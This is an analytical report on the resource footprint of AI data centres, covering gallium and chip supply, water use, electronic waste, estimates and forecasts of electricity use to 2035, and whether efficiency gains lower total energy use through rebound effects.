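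The problem with gallium, which is used in power electronics and some chips, is that it has few suppliers. China refines 95% of the world's gallium, according to the IEA. Gallium is mainly a by-product of aluminium and zinc, and companies don't open aluminium plants to produce gallium, so a higher price does little to increase supply. Other countries could recover more from the ore they already process, but they would first have to build the equipment. A trade dispute could therefore cause a shortage within months, even with plenty of gallium still in the ground. Silicon is an even clearer case, since it is one of the most common elements on Earth but the ability to purify it and turn it into advanced chips is scarce.

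### Water taken and water lost

Water withdrawn is all the water taken from a river, aquifer or public supply. Water consumed is the part that doesn't go back, usually because it has evaporated. A power station that pumps river water through its condensers withdraws a huge amount but returns nearly all of it, slightly warmer. A station with cooling towers withdraws much less but evaporates most of it. A headline figure that isn't labelled as withdrawal or consumption could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

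Many data centres evaporate water on site to get rid of heat, and the power stations that supply them use water too. Sealed cooling saves water on site but often takes more electricity, which may only move the water use to a power station. Wind and solar power largely avoid this problem because they need hardly any water to run.

In a study of its Gemini assistant, Google estimated that the median prompt used 0.26 millilitres of water, while Mistral estimated 45 millilitres for a 400-token reply. Google counted only the cooling water at its own data centres, whereas Mistral included water from the rest of the life cycle. The models and reply lengths also differ, so what the companies counted may not explain the whole gap.

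Worldwide, AI uses very little water compared with farming. In *Energy and AI*, the IEA estimated that data centres consume about 560 billion litres (0.56 cubic kilometres) of water a year, including the water used to generate their electricity. That is around 0.01% of the roughly 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water people withdraw each year.

But water is expensive to move, so a world total is a poor guide to conditions in any particular place. In 2021 Google's data centres in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, used about 1.3 billion litres, more than a quarter of the city's water use, according to city records released after a legal dispute with a newspaper. The Columbia River carries that much past the city in about four minutes, but the city takes most of its water from the much smaller Mill Creek basin in the hills above it. Evaporative cooling also needs the most water in hot, dry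 weather, when supply from a small basin is lowest.

### A stock of machines and a flow of scrap

Daly's point that a fleet of cars needs fewer replacements the longer each car lasts also applies to chips. A fleet of 10 million AI chips with a five-year life needs 2 million new chips a year, and scraps 2 million old ones, even if AI has stopped growing. With a three-year life, it needs 3.3 million. While the fleet is growing, scrap lags behind purchases. If Nvidia's cards last five years, those sold in early 2022 will retire in early 2027, at about 200,000 a quarter, and those sold in late 2024 will retire in late 2029, at more than a million a quarter. This fivefold rise in scrap would happen even if Nvidia sold no more cards.

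The lifespan of AI chips is uncertain. Falk and colleagues assume one to three years, citing a study of 18,688 GPUs in which the average time to a failure was about 2.8 years. A failure in that study was anything that required intervention, including repairs, so it doesn't show that a typical chip is unusable after three years. Falk and colleagues also cite reports of chips lasting five years under heavy use and seven under moderate use. Operators often retire working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity, but in a shortage they could keep the old ones.

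The world produced about 64 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022, up from 34 million in 2010, and may produce 82 million in 2030, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026). AI's share is small so far. Four million cards a year weigh about 6,000 tonnes, and even if whole servers weighed ten times as much as their cards, the total would be about 0.1% of the world's electronic waste. Wang and colleagues, whose model Morand's team cites, estimated in 2024 that generative AI could produce a total of 1.2 to 5 million tonnes from 2020 to 2030.

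Estimates of how much electronic waste is recycled conflict. Tubaro cites the 2024 edition of a global survey in which more than three-quarters of electronic waste went undocumented, so less than a quarter was documented as collected and recycled. Wilson and colleagues say the recycled share fell from 24% to less than 5%, which is hard to reconcile with that survey. Neither figure is specific to data centres, whose owners handle equipment in bulk and could probably recycle more of it than households do. Life-cycle studies are weakest on what happens to discarded equipment, because their databases leave out illegal and informal disposal, where much of the lead and cadmium escapes.

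The scrap is also worth little. An A100 that cost more than $10,000 new contains metals worth perhaps $20 to $30. A recycler can recover the copper and gold, but not the precise arrangement of billions of transistors that made the card valuable.

Hardware is probably a more serious problem than electricity in a declining-resource future, whereas operators in a low-energy future that people have chosen can plan for replacements. An operator that loses half its power can switch off half its chips, or run them all more slowly, and restore full capacity when the power returns. But if it can't buy new chips, it permanently loses capacity as the old ones fail. If its chips last five years and are evenly spread in age, it loses a fifth of the original fleet each year. Running chips gently and taking spare parts from failed machines might extend the fleet's life to a decade.

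New chips depend on many suppliers, from gallium refiners to the few factories that can make the most advanced designs. Those factories cost tens of billions of dollars and need a large, steady market to recover that cost. A shrinking economy could therefore lose the ability to make leading AI chips long before it ran out of any of the metals in them.

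## Total electricity use so far and forecasts to 2035

Chip sales are the main evidence for how much electricity AI uses. Because there is so little official reporting, researchers estimate consumption from server shipments, the biggest companies' reports, or satellite images of building sites. The two most detailed estimates of the world total for 2025 are within 10% of each other. Estimates for single countries differ much more, and forecasts for 2030 differ by more than 250 TWh.

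### Estimating what nobody has metered

The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) uses a method that the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California developed over two decades. It starts with the number of servers shipped each year, which market research firms track. An assumption about how long servers last then gives the number still running. The average power of each kind of server is:

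average power = (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation + idle power

Utilisation is the share of a server's capacity doing useful work. A server that draws 1 kilowatt at full load and 0.35 kilowatts when idle would average 0.675 kilowatts at 50% utilisation and 0.805 kilowatts at 70%, which is 19% more. The IEA adds the electricity used by storage and network equipment, then multiplies the total by a PUE for each region and type of data centre.

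The shipment figures in this calculation are reliable, but utilisation and server lifetimes are much less certain, and the IEA applies American estimates of both to the whole world. If shipments grow by 20% a year, assuming that servers last six years instead of five adds 11% to the number in use. It adds less to electricity use, because the oldest servers are usually the least powerful. The world total could therefore easily be wrong by 10%.

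Company reports cover only part of the industry. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, used about 110 TWh in their data centres in 2024, which was about a quarter of the world total and a fifth more than in 2023. That number is partly an estimate, because the IEA had to work out Amazon's electricity use from its water use.

Satellite images are more useful for new AI sites, which are too big to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* combines images with building permits, and by September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Since mid-2024, the largest power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the largest computing capacity every seven. These rates imply that computing capacity per watt at the largest sites grows about 43% a year, close to the 44% O'Neill and colleagues estimated for leading chips.

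The largest AI data centres are not typical. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The IEA used satellite images to follow 21 very large AI sites in the United States, each designed for between 600 MW and 5 GW. Their finished floor space tripled in 18 months, and their capacity, which the IEA estimated from that floor space, passed 6 GW. Satellite images show new roofs and the fans on top of them, but not how many racks are installed or how heavily they are used. The images are therefore much better for checking whether a project exists than for measuring its electricity use.

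### Why the totals for 2025 differ

The research and advisory company Gartner (2026) estimates that data centres used 447 TWh of electricity in 2025, 8% less than the IEA's estimate of 485 TWh.

The two estimates differ more in their components than in their totals. Gartner attributes 288 TWh to servers and 159 TWh to "cooling and other infrastructure", whereas the IEA attributes 352 TWh to computing equipment and 133 TWh to everything else. This may be partly because the IEA counts storage and network equipment as computing, while Gartner has no separate line for them and may include them under infrastructure. That wouldn't explain the 38 TWh difference between the totals, which must come from different assumptions about how many machines are running, how heavily they are used or how much cooling they need. Gartner hasn't published enough detail to show which.

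Gartner's and the IEA's estimates of AI electricity use in 2025 are close. Gartner estimates 95 TWh for AI servers, or about 147 TWh with a proportional share of the infrastructure. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use around 465 TWh in 2030, a little more than three times as much as in 2025, which implies about 150 TWh in 2025. The two organisations define AI use differently, so some of this agreement may be coincidence.

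Estimates for individual countries disagree much more. *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%* (Storrow, 2026) reports estimates by the International Data Center Authority, a think tank, of 256 TWh for the United States and 74 TWh for China. The IEA’s estimates are 224 TWh and 117 TWh, so its figure for China is about 58% higher. Yet the combined totals for the two countries are close, at 330 TWh and 341 TWh. It seems easier to estimate how many servers exist than where they are. The IEA divides its world total between regions partly using market revenues and a 2016 index of how digital each economy is.

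David Mytton, who has studied data-centre energy estimates for years, is more positive about the American figures. He writes in *AI data center energy in 2026* that estimates of past use now broadly agree, and compares Lawrence Berkeley's 176 TWh for 2023 with the IEA's 183 TWh for 2024. For 2023, however, the IEA's table gives 154 TWh, about 12% less than Lawrence Berkeley's figure, even though the IEA borrowed the laboratory's method. The evidence is still much better than in 2022, when Mytton reviewed 258 estimates from 46 publications and found only two reliable sources for them.

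### Flat for most of a decade, then growing fast

The best-known account of data centre electricity use in the 2010s is *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020), by Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, which also built its estimates from counts of equipment. It estimated that the world's data centres used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, an increase of only 6%, while the amount of computing they did rose more than sixfold.

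Mytton attributes the flat decade to better equipment, better cooling, virtualisation (running many separate systems on one physical server) and the move from companies' own server rooms to large cloud data centres. The equation for average power shows why the move saved so much electricity. Ten office servers at 10% utilisation, with the same maximum and idle power as before, together draw 4.15 kilowatts. Two of those servers at 50% can do the same work on 1.35 kilowatts. With cooling included, at a PUE of 1.89 for the server room and 1.13 for the cloud, the totals are 7.8 and 1.5 kilowatts, so electricity use falls by four-fifths without any improvement in the servers.

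A company can move into large, modern data centres only once, and AI developers started there. There is little left to save on cooling in these data centres, since at a PUE of 1.13 even eliminating all overhead would cut electricity use by less than 12%.

The IEA estimates that data centres run by businesses for their own use consumed 115 TWh in 2025, with an average PUE of 1.89. Reducing their energy overheads to those of a hyperscale site would save about 46 TWh, equal to eight months' growth in total data centre electricity use at the 2025 rate. Moving their work onto fewer, busier servers would save more. However, the IEA's central forecast is that these sites will use almost twice as much electricity by 2030.

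Future efficiency gains will have to come from better chips, smaller or better-designed models, and smarter scheduling. In the 2010s, efficiency improved by about 25% a year and computing grew at almost the same rate, so electricity use stayed flat. AI's efficiency is improving much faster than that, but demand for AI has grown even faster.

Data centre electricity use began to climb again towards the end of the 2010s. The rise from 205 TWh in 2018 to the IEA's 360 TWh in 2023 implies growth of about 12% a year, although the two figures come from different models. The IEA's figures for 2024 and 2025 are 416 TWh and 485 TWh, increases of 16% and 17%. Total world electricity demand grew by 3% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*.

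Most of the recent growth in data centres' electricity use comes from AI. If AI-focused data centres increased their use by 50%, from about 100 TWh in 2024 to about 150 TWh in 2025, they account for roughly 50 of the 69 TWh that all data centres added, and use at other data centres grew by about 6%. Gartner finds a larger gap, with electricity use rising by 84% for AI servers and 0.9% for conventional ones.

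This contrast may become less clear as people use more AI agents, because much of their work runs on ordinary processors (CPUs). Mytton quotes Amazon telling investors in 2026 that agents were driving "massive CPU demand". Some growth that looks conventional could therefore be due to AI, and a forecast based only on GPUs would miss it.

### Forecasts for 2030 and 2035

The IEA forecasts electricity use with the method it uses to estimate past use, but based on the shipments the industry expects over the next five years. In its April 2026 central forecast, the Base Case, yearly shipments of AI chips rise by a factor of 2.2 between 2025 and 2030. Electricity use at AI-focused sites rises by more, because each year's chips add to those already running and new chips usually draw more power. The power draw of Nvidia's chips rose from around 400 watts in 2020 to 1,000 watts in the Blackwell generation.

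The other three cases change the Base Case's assumptions. In Lift-Off, people adopt AI faster and suppliers overcome most shortages. In Headwinds, AI earns less than investors hoped, and local opposition and power shortages delay construction. High Efficiency has the same demand as the Base Case but meets it with better-sized models and more efficient equipment, so it assumes that cheaper AI does not increase use.

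| Case (April 2026) | Electricity use in 2030 (TWh) | Electricity use in 2035 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | 1,008 | 1,637 |
| Base | 945 | 1,193 |
| High Efficiency | 868 | 1,013 |
| Headwinds | 833 | 942 |

The IEA rounds its Base Case figure for 2030 to 950 TWh, almost double the 2025 level. For 2035, it also gives a range of 700 to 1,700 TWh, which is wider than the range of cases in its own table. This appears to be left over from its 2025 study, whose lowest case was much lower. In the most pessimistic current case for AI, data centres still use nearly twice as much electricity in 2035 as in 2025.

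The agency raised its forecast in *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published on 19 November. It expects data centres to use roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy consumption could double by 2030 straining grids, IEA warns* (2026). That is only about 5% more than in April's main scenario, but almost exactly the same as in April's high case, Lift-Off.

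Gartner's forecasts are higher again, at 565 TWh in 2026, 702 TWh in 2027 and over 1,200 TWh in 2030. They imply average growth of about 22% a year from 2025, compared with 14% in the IEA's Base Case.

Nearly all of this difference comes from how much capacity Gartner and the IEA expect companies to build. Gartner expects data centres to reach 290 GW by 2030, while the IEA expects 226 GW, and both assume that actual use will average a little under half of capacity. It will take a while to find out which forecast is closer. The IEA starts from a higher total, so steady growth in its Base Case would give about 554 TWh in 2026, almost the same as Gartner's figure. The gap would reach 11% in 2027, about as large as the uncertainty in the totals.

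Growth on this scale depends on investors. The IEA estimates that its Base Case requires $3.9 trillion of investment in data centres between 2026 and 2030. The largest cloud companies planned to spend about $715 billion in 2026, nearly all the cash their businesses would bring in, so further growth depends increasingly on borrowing. A fall in investor confidence could quickly slow construction. However, a case study of Anthropic by Epoch AI suggests that financing is unlikely to be the first constraint on the leading developers. The IEA expects shortages of equipment and grid connections to matter more in the near term.

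Forecasts beyond 2030 are much less reliable. In the IEA's Base Case, growth drops from 14% a year before 2030 to about 5% afterwards. The industry's shipment projections reach only about five years ahead, so the slowdown is largely an assumption. If electricity use kept growing at 14% a year, it would pass 1,800 TWh in 2035, more than in any of the four cases. The IEA calls its 2035 figures exploratory and says growth could be higher as chip factories and grids catch up with demand.

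Even with fast growth, data centres would use only a small share of the world's energy in 2035. They would use 4.3 EJ in the Base Case and 5.9 EJ in Lift-Off. If the world's final energy use grows by 1% a year, these would be about 0.8% and 1.1% of the total, compared with 0.4% in 2025. The IEA also expects data centres' emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions. If a society were trying to cut its total energy use, a doubling or tripling of data centres' share would still mean that every other sector had to shrink a little more.

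### From an announcement to a working data centre

Forecasters can also start from the data centres that developers want to build. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research body with close ties to electricity companies, counts existing and announced projects in the United States and assumes how many will go ahead and how heavily operators will use them. It estimates that US data centres will use between 383 and 793 TWh in 2030, according to Mytton. The gap between those figures is almost as much electricity as all the world's data centres used in 2024.

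Forecasts based on equipment are mostly lower. The IEA forecasts 426 TWh for the United States in 2030, near the bottom of EPRI's range. Lawrence Berkeley forecasts 325 to 580 TWh for 2028, and the IEA's central case would give about 330 TWh that year if growth were steady. Mytton considers the highest scenarios unrealistic because operators have a strong financial reason to become more efficient. He describes EPRI's work as a map of where developers want the grid to expand, which is useful to grid planners.

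Proposed projects can require more power than a whole region's peak demand. In Texas, requests from large users to connect to the grid rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026, according to the IEA. The state's record peak demand is 85 GW. Data centres accounted for about 160 GW of the requests, nearly twice the capacity of the world's hyperscale and rented data centres. In Alberta, requests for 16 GW exceeded the province's peak demand, and the grid operator temporarily limited new connections to 1.2 GW. Britain's 140 proposed data centres would need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

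The supply of chips alone rules out most of this. After allowing for cooling, 160 GW of data centres in Texas would hold about 130 GW of computing equipment. The IEA expects the world to add around 20 GW of AI servers a year by 2030, so filling these sites with AI servers would take more than six years of world production at that rate. At typical rates of use, the sites would also consume about 670 TWh a year, far more than the IEA expects all US data centres to use in 2030.

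Developers often apply for more grid connections than they will use, because a place in the queue is valuable and often cheap to get. They can apply in several places and build wherever the grid is ready first. Grid operators have begun to ask for larger deposits and proof that projects are ready, which should remove some speculative requests. Other projects are delayed or cancelled later. In the second quarter of 2025, local opposition blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion, and developers in China have cancelled many projects after officials warned against overinvestment.

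Data centres that do get built also use less electricity than their announced capacity implies. Operators often ask for a larger connection than they need at first, fill the building gradually and keep backup equipment. The load also varies during normal operation. As a result, the IEA's figures for 2025 show an average draw of only 55 GW from 114 GW of installed capacity. Multiplying a site's announced gigawatts by the number of hours in a year will probably give about twice its actual annual electricity use.

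Forecasters can also discount announcements too heavily. Developers in the Middle East have proposed almost 10 GW of data centres, but the IEA's Base Case has the region's capacity growing only from 0.4 GW in 2025 to 0.7 GW in 2030. One gigawatt-scale site finished by then would make that forecast badly wrong. Project lists also omit sites that haven't been announced yet. Epoch AI finds that the largest sites can go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a data centre that opens in 2030 may not appear on any list until 2028. Satellite images help because they show construction, which is stronger evidence of a developer's commitment than a place in a grid-connection queue, since clearing land and pouring concrete cost far more.

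### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in the *Forbes* article *Dig more coal – the PCs are coming* that the internet already used 8% of American electricity and that the digital economy would need half of the grid within a decade. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley found that the 8% estimate was about eight times too high, but the claim about half the grid continued to circulate for years. Storrow reports an estimate that data centres now use about 6% of American electricity, after several years of an AI boom. Huber and Mills also counted office computers and network equipment, so the comparison isn't exact, but no reasonable definition would bring the share close to half.

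*On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology* (Andrae and Edler, 2015) forecast that data centres would use about 1,100 TWh in 2030 in its best case, about 3,000 TWh in its expected case and about 8,000 TWh in its worst case. News reports often quoted the worst case, which is more than eight times the IEA's Base Case, and this helped to damage the whole field's reputation.

They projected the growth of data traffic and assumed a rate at which the electricity used per unit of data would fall. If that rate is 5% a year instead of 15%, total use after 15 years is more than five times as high. Traffic is also a poor measure of the work a data centre does. Streaming a film moves a lot of data with little calculation, while a long piece of AI reasoning takes a lot of calculation but moves little data.

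Many forecasts of AI's energy use multiplied the energy of one query by the growth in users. Mytton criticises this method because both the energy per query and what people ask for were changing every few months.

The failure of the old forecasts doesn't mean high forecasts are always wrong. Gartner now forecasts over 1,200 TWh for 2030, which is above Andrae and Edler's best case. Their expected and worst cases still look far too high, but dismissing the whole range in 2020, after a decade in which electricity use had barely grown, would have been overconfident.

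Recent forecasts have erred in both directions. In January 2024, the IEA warned in *Electricity 2024* that data centres, AI and cryptocurrencies together could use more than 1,000 TWh by 2026, which now looks too high even after allowing for cryptocurrencies. Later that year, the IEA played down AI in its World Energy Outlook, according to Latitude Media's *AI is not a primary driver of electricity demand*. The IEA called projections for data centres "tentative" and suggested that growth by 2030 could vary by as much as 170 TWh between its cases. That range was probably much too narrow, since Gartner's forecast and the IEA's Headwinds Case are now more than 360 TWh apart.

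Gartner's forecast for data centre electricity use in 2030 has also risen quickly, from 980 TWh in November 2025 to over 1,200 TWh seven months later. Its estimate for 2025 hardly changed, so the revision came almost entirely from higher expectations of future construction.

Data centres' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, in line with the IEA's April 2025 forecast. But forecasting one year ahead is fairly easy, because most of the data centres that will open are already under construction and most of the servers are on order. A forecaster looking to 2030 also has to guess what people will use AI for. Few forecasts made before ChatGPT's release in 2022 could have allowed for agents that work for hours on one instruction.

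### Data centres and other new demand

The IEA estimates that data centres will account for slightly less than 10% of the growth in world electricity demand to 2030. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports a forecast that world consumption will rise from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030. Data centres add 460 TWh in the Base Case, or 8.5% of this increase. Their share would be about 9.5% using the IEA's November figure and about 14% using Gartner's forecast.

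Industry, buildings and transport will account for most of the rest, according to PV Tech's *Electricity demand to grow rapidly in ‘new era’ for energy, says IEA*. Air conditioning will add to demand from buildings, and electric cars will add to demand from transport. Around 80% of the new demand will come from emerging and developing countries, and China alone will account for almost half. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* lists growing industrial use, electric vehicles, air conditioning and data centres as the main causes.

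If data centres stopped growing in 2025 and nothing else changed, world electricity demand would rise by about 3.3% a year to 2030 instead of 3.6%.

However, some of the other new demand reduces total energy use. Electric cars and heat pumps add to electricity demand, but they use much less energy than the petrol cars and gas boilers they replace. A new data centre usually doesn't replace anything that burns fuel, so nearly all of its electricity adds to total energy use, unless its AI saves energy elsewhere. Compared with electric cars, data centres therefore add more to total energy use than their share of electricity growth suggests.

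Data centres account for a much larger share of demand growth in the United States. Digitalisation World's *AI is set to drive surging electricity demand from data centres* quotes the IEA's executive director as saying in 2025 that they were on course to account for almost half of the growth in the country's electricity demand. The IEA's newer *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* expects American demand to rise by close to 2% a year, more than twice the rate of the past decade. That would add roughly 440 TWh between 2025 and 2030, about 200 TWh of it from data centres. In EPRI's highest scenario, data centres alone would add more than 550 TWh, so total American demand would grow faster than the IEA expects even if all other demand stayed flat.

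The American share is high partly because electricity use in the rest of the economy is growing slowly. The IEA expects data centres in China to add 160 TWh by 2030, not far below the American figure, but this would be only about 6% of the country's growth in electricity use because factories, cars and air conditioners are adding much more. In its 2025 study, the IEA expected data centres to account for more than half of the growth in Japan, where other demand is nearly flat.

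Data centre demand is also more concentrated than national averages show. Data centres use 20% to 30% of the electricity in some of the states and cities where they cluster, and over half of the new capacity in the pipeline is in existing clusters. Of the 21 very large American sites that the IEA tracked by satellite, 19 are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people, and many of them will eventually use far more electricity than the nearby city.

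## Studies of whether efficiency lowers total energy use

Data centres keep using more electricity even as they become more efficient. The English economist William Stanley Jevons described a similar pattern in *The Coal Question* (1865). Scottish ironworks had cut the coal they needed per ton of iron by more than two-thirds, yet their total coal use rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863, so they must have been making over thirty times as much iron. Jevons argued that efficiency had increased coal use by making iron cheap enough for people to find many more uses for it.

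His example doesn't prove that efficiency caused all the growth. Railways needed iron anyway, and the hot-blast furnaces that saved coal also let Scottish ironmasters smelt local ore that had been hard to use. The same problem arises with AI, because models have gained new abilities while becoming cheaper to run.

Economists call it direct rebound when efficiency makes something cheaper and people use more of it. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites Meta, which found that its electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because the gains encouraged new uses. Indirect rebound happens when people spend the money or time they save on something else that uses energy, such as a trip taken while a robot does the housework. Economy-wide rebound happens through growth, as higher productivity raises incomes and people buy more overall.

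### When use outgrows the saving

The arithmetic of direct rebound starts from a simple product:

total energy use = number of tasks × energy per task

How many more tasks people run depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose the price of a task falls in step with the energy it needs, and nothing else changes. With a constant elasticity ε:

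new total ÷ old total = (new energy per task ÷ old energy per task)^(1 − ε)

Total energy use falls if ε is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. For a tenfold fall in energy per task, the results are:

| Elasticity | Number of tasks | Total energy use | Share of the saving lost to rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 0.32 times as much | 24% |
| 1 | 10 times as many | unchanged | 100% |
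| 1.18 | 15 times as many | 1.5 times as much | 156% |

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) provide the best available estimate for AI in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, using data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to many companies' models. Their preliminary short-run price elasticities of demand are just above one, which they say suggests "limited scope for Jevons-Paradox effects". That is fair if the paradox means a large increase in total use. But if price fell in proportion to energy use per task, any elasticity above one would mean that efficiency gains raise total energy use. At an elasticity of 1.1, a tenfold efficiency gain would raise it by 26%.

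The true elasticity for AI as a whole could be lower or higher. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that some new models on OpenRouter mainly attracted new users, while others mainly took users from rivals. If a price cut also takes some customers from rivals, total use rises by less than the use of the cheaper model. On the other hand, a short-run estimate leaves out the products that developers will build later because models have become cheap.

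*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens processed through OpenRouter, describes overall demand as inelastic and finds some Jevons-like growth among very cheap, fast models. But expensive models are usually better, so comparing the use of cheap and expensive models doesn't show how much use of the same model would change if it became cheaper.

Prices also don't follow energy very closely. In a later version of their study, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report that the price of a given level of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold. Yet the average price customers pay has stayed fairly flat, according to the abstract of a talk by Fradkin at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), presumably because many switched to better models. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for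 the middle class. Prices of the leading models showed no clear trend, because those that reason before answering cost on average 31.5 times as much as those that don't.

The size of the rebound also depends on the source of the efficiency gain. Electricity is only about 5% to 8% of the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre, by van Berkel's figures, if the building and hardware last five years. A chip that halved the electricity per task but cost just as much to buy would therefore cut the cost of a task by 4% at most. At an elasticity of 1.1, people would run up to 5% more tasks, and nearly all of the electricity saving would remain. A model that needs half as many operations per task also needs half as many chips, so the price could fall by almost half and the rebound would be much larger. Most of AI's recent efficiency gains have been of this second kind.

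Rebound can also happen without any change in price. An operator that has more customers than its grid connection can serve will run more chips with whatever electricity it saves.

### Fifteen times as many tasks

If energy per task fell tenfold while electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose 50%, those data centres ran fifteen times as many tasks as before (1.5 ÷ 0.1), assuming both figures describe the same work.

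Some researchers see rebound in figures like these. *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026) describes the rise in data centres' electricity use as "consistent with a rebound effect", and *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) takes a similar view of falling prices and growing use. *Photons = Tokens* goes further, attributing an "explosion of demand" to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in January 2025 released a leading model with about a tenth of the usual running cost.

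Rising use is also consistent with causes other than efficiency. The IEA reports that the main AI providers had three times as many active users as a year earlier and five times as much revenue. Many customers were paying for things that earlier models couldn't do at any price, such as long programming tasks. Investors paid for data centres because they expected future demand. *Imposing AI* (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025) documents how companies also used software design to push AI on people who hadn't asked for it. Efficiency probably helped here too, since a company is more likely to add AI to every search if each answer costs it very little.

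Measuring rebound requires an estimate of what would have happened without the efficiency gain. The same fifteenfold growth in tasks can imply almost any amount of rebound, depending on that estimate:

| What would have happened if energy per task had not fallen | Energy use compared with the year before | Rebound |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks would have grown fifteenfold anyway | 15 times | 0% |
| New abilities and investment would have raised tasks 4.5-fold | 4.5 times | 26% |
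| Operators would have used all the power they could get | 1.5 times | 100% |
| Tasks would not have grown at all | unchanged | 156% |

The 4.5-fold case uses the revenue figure. If revenue rose fivefold and tasks fifteenfold, the average price per task fell by two-thirds. At an elasticity of 1.1, that price drop would multiply the number of tasks by 3.3, and other causes would account for the remaining factor of 4.5. This is a rough illustration because the revenue and electricity figures cover different groups of companies.

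Zero rebound is impossible in practice, because nobody could have supplied AI data centres with fifteen times as much electricity within a year. Even 4.5 times as much seems infeasible. Much of the growth therefore depended on efficiency, and a rebound near 100% is plausible while power and chips are scarce. But nobody has measured the rebound, and I would distrust any single figure.

*The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) reports that data centres' workload grew by 340% over a period before the AI boom, while their energy use rose by 20% to 70%. Energy per unit of work must therefore have fallen by 61% to 73%. Without that fall, the same work would have taken 4.4 times as much energy as at the start of the period. But perhaps nobody would have paid for that much work, so it is unclear whether efficiency lowered total energy use.

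### Five tests for claims about sustainability

Companies often cite efficiency as evidence that their growth is sustainable. *Plateau That Never Comes* (Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) proposes five tests for such claims and applies them to the sustainability reports of Google, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Meta and Equinix, which rents out space in data centres.

| Test | Question | Companies listed as failing |
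|---|---|---|
| Metric | Is the total falling, or only the impact per unit of work? | Google, AWS, Meta, Equinix |
| Boundary | Does the claim cover hardware, water, waste and local effects? | Google, AWS, Microsoft, Equinix |
| Reinvestment | Did the savings reduce demand, or pay for more computing? | None |
| Burden shifting | Did the impact fall, or move to another place, time or account? | Microsoft, Meta |
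| Governance | Does a binding limit turn efficiency into lower total use? | All five |

Google reported that it got over six times as much computing from each unit of electricity as five years earlier, but also that its data centres' electricity use rose by 27% in 2024. AWS highlighted designs that cut the energy used by cooling and other mechanical equipment by up to 46%. Microsoft reported lower emissions from its own operations and purchased energy, while its total emissions rose. All five companies promised cleaner growth, but none promised that its energy use would level off.

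Gujral and colleagues are right that these figures don't show a falling total, but their tests provide less evidence about rebound than one might expect. The reinvestment test comes closest to measuring it, and they list no company as failing it, perhaps because companies rarely report what happened to the savings. They list all five as lacking a binding limit on growth, but very few companies in any industry have one.

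They also say that a claim "begins to function as greenwashing" if it presents growth as sustainable while failing the burden-shifting and governance tests. They say this describes the claim's effect, not the company's motives, but "greenwashing" still seems too strong for a company that openly reports a 27% rise in electricity use. It fits better when a company uses a good efficiency figure to suggest that its total impact is under control.

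Gujral and colleagues want those who wish to expand to bear the burden of proof. They propose digital sufficiency, which means strategies that reduce the total energy and resources that digital technology needs. Governments could cap data centres' electricity use, favour scientific and public-interest work when power is scarce, and make companies justify replacing hardware. Software could use smaller models by default and stop running AI features automatically. As Daly argued, a cap would also stop rebound from raising total energy use.

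This burden of proof is demanding, though, and imposing it is a political choice. A new hospital or railway also uses energy and materials, and would fail the same test unless its builders could count what it replaced. The case for a stricter rule for AI depends on how much people value its extra uses.

### The case for a plateau

Some researchers expect efficiency gains to eventually offset rising demand. In 2022 Patterson and colleagues, mostly at Google, argued that the carbon footprint of training machine-learning models would level off and then shrink if developers adopted the best existing methods. Others expect AI use to grow more slowly after an initial boom, or expect companies to reuse large models and train new ones less often.

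Gujral and colleagues object to these arguments because an improvement in one part of the system does not show that the whole has improved. Cheaper training can lead to more models and more users. Synthetic data (text or images that a model generates for training) may save some work but takes computing to produce and check. Running jobs when the grid is clean lowers their emissions but may make room for more jobs.

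Their criticism is less fair to the studies of the 2010s. Masanet and colleagues found that data centres' electricity use had barely grown in eight years. They estimated the total for the whole industry, including servers, storage, networks and cooling, rather than inferring it from one improving component. Their study left out the impact of making the hardware, so it fails the boundary test, but it shows that efficiency can keep up with fast-growing demand for most of a decade.

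There is also some evidence of saturation elsewhere in the economy. The IEA reports that energy demand per person in advanced economies has fallen by 15% since the mid-2000s, while GDP per person has risen by a quarter. There is a limit to how much heating a home needs and to how many chatbot replies people can read.

AI agents weaken this argument because they can work for hours without anybody reading their output. The IEA notes that agents can make demand for computing independent of human attention. The number of agents at work could therefore keep growing long after every adult has a chatbot. It may level off once extra work is no longer worth its cost, but nobody knows where that point is.

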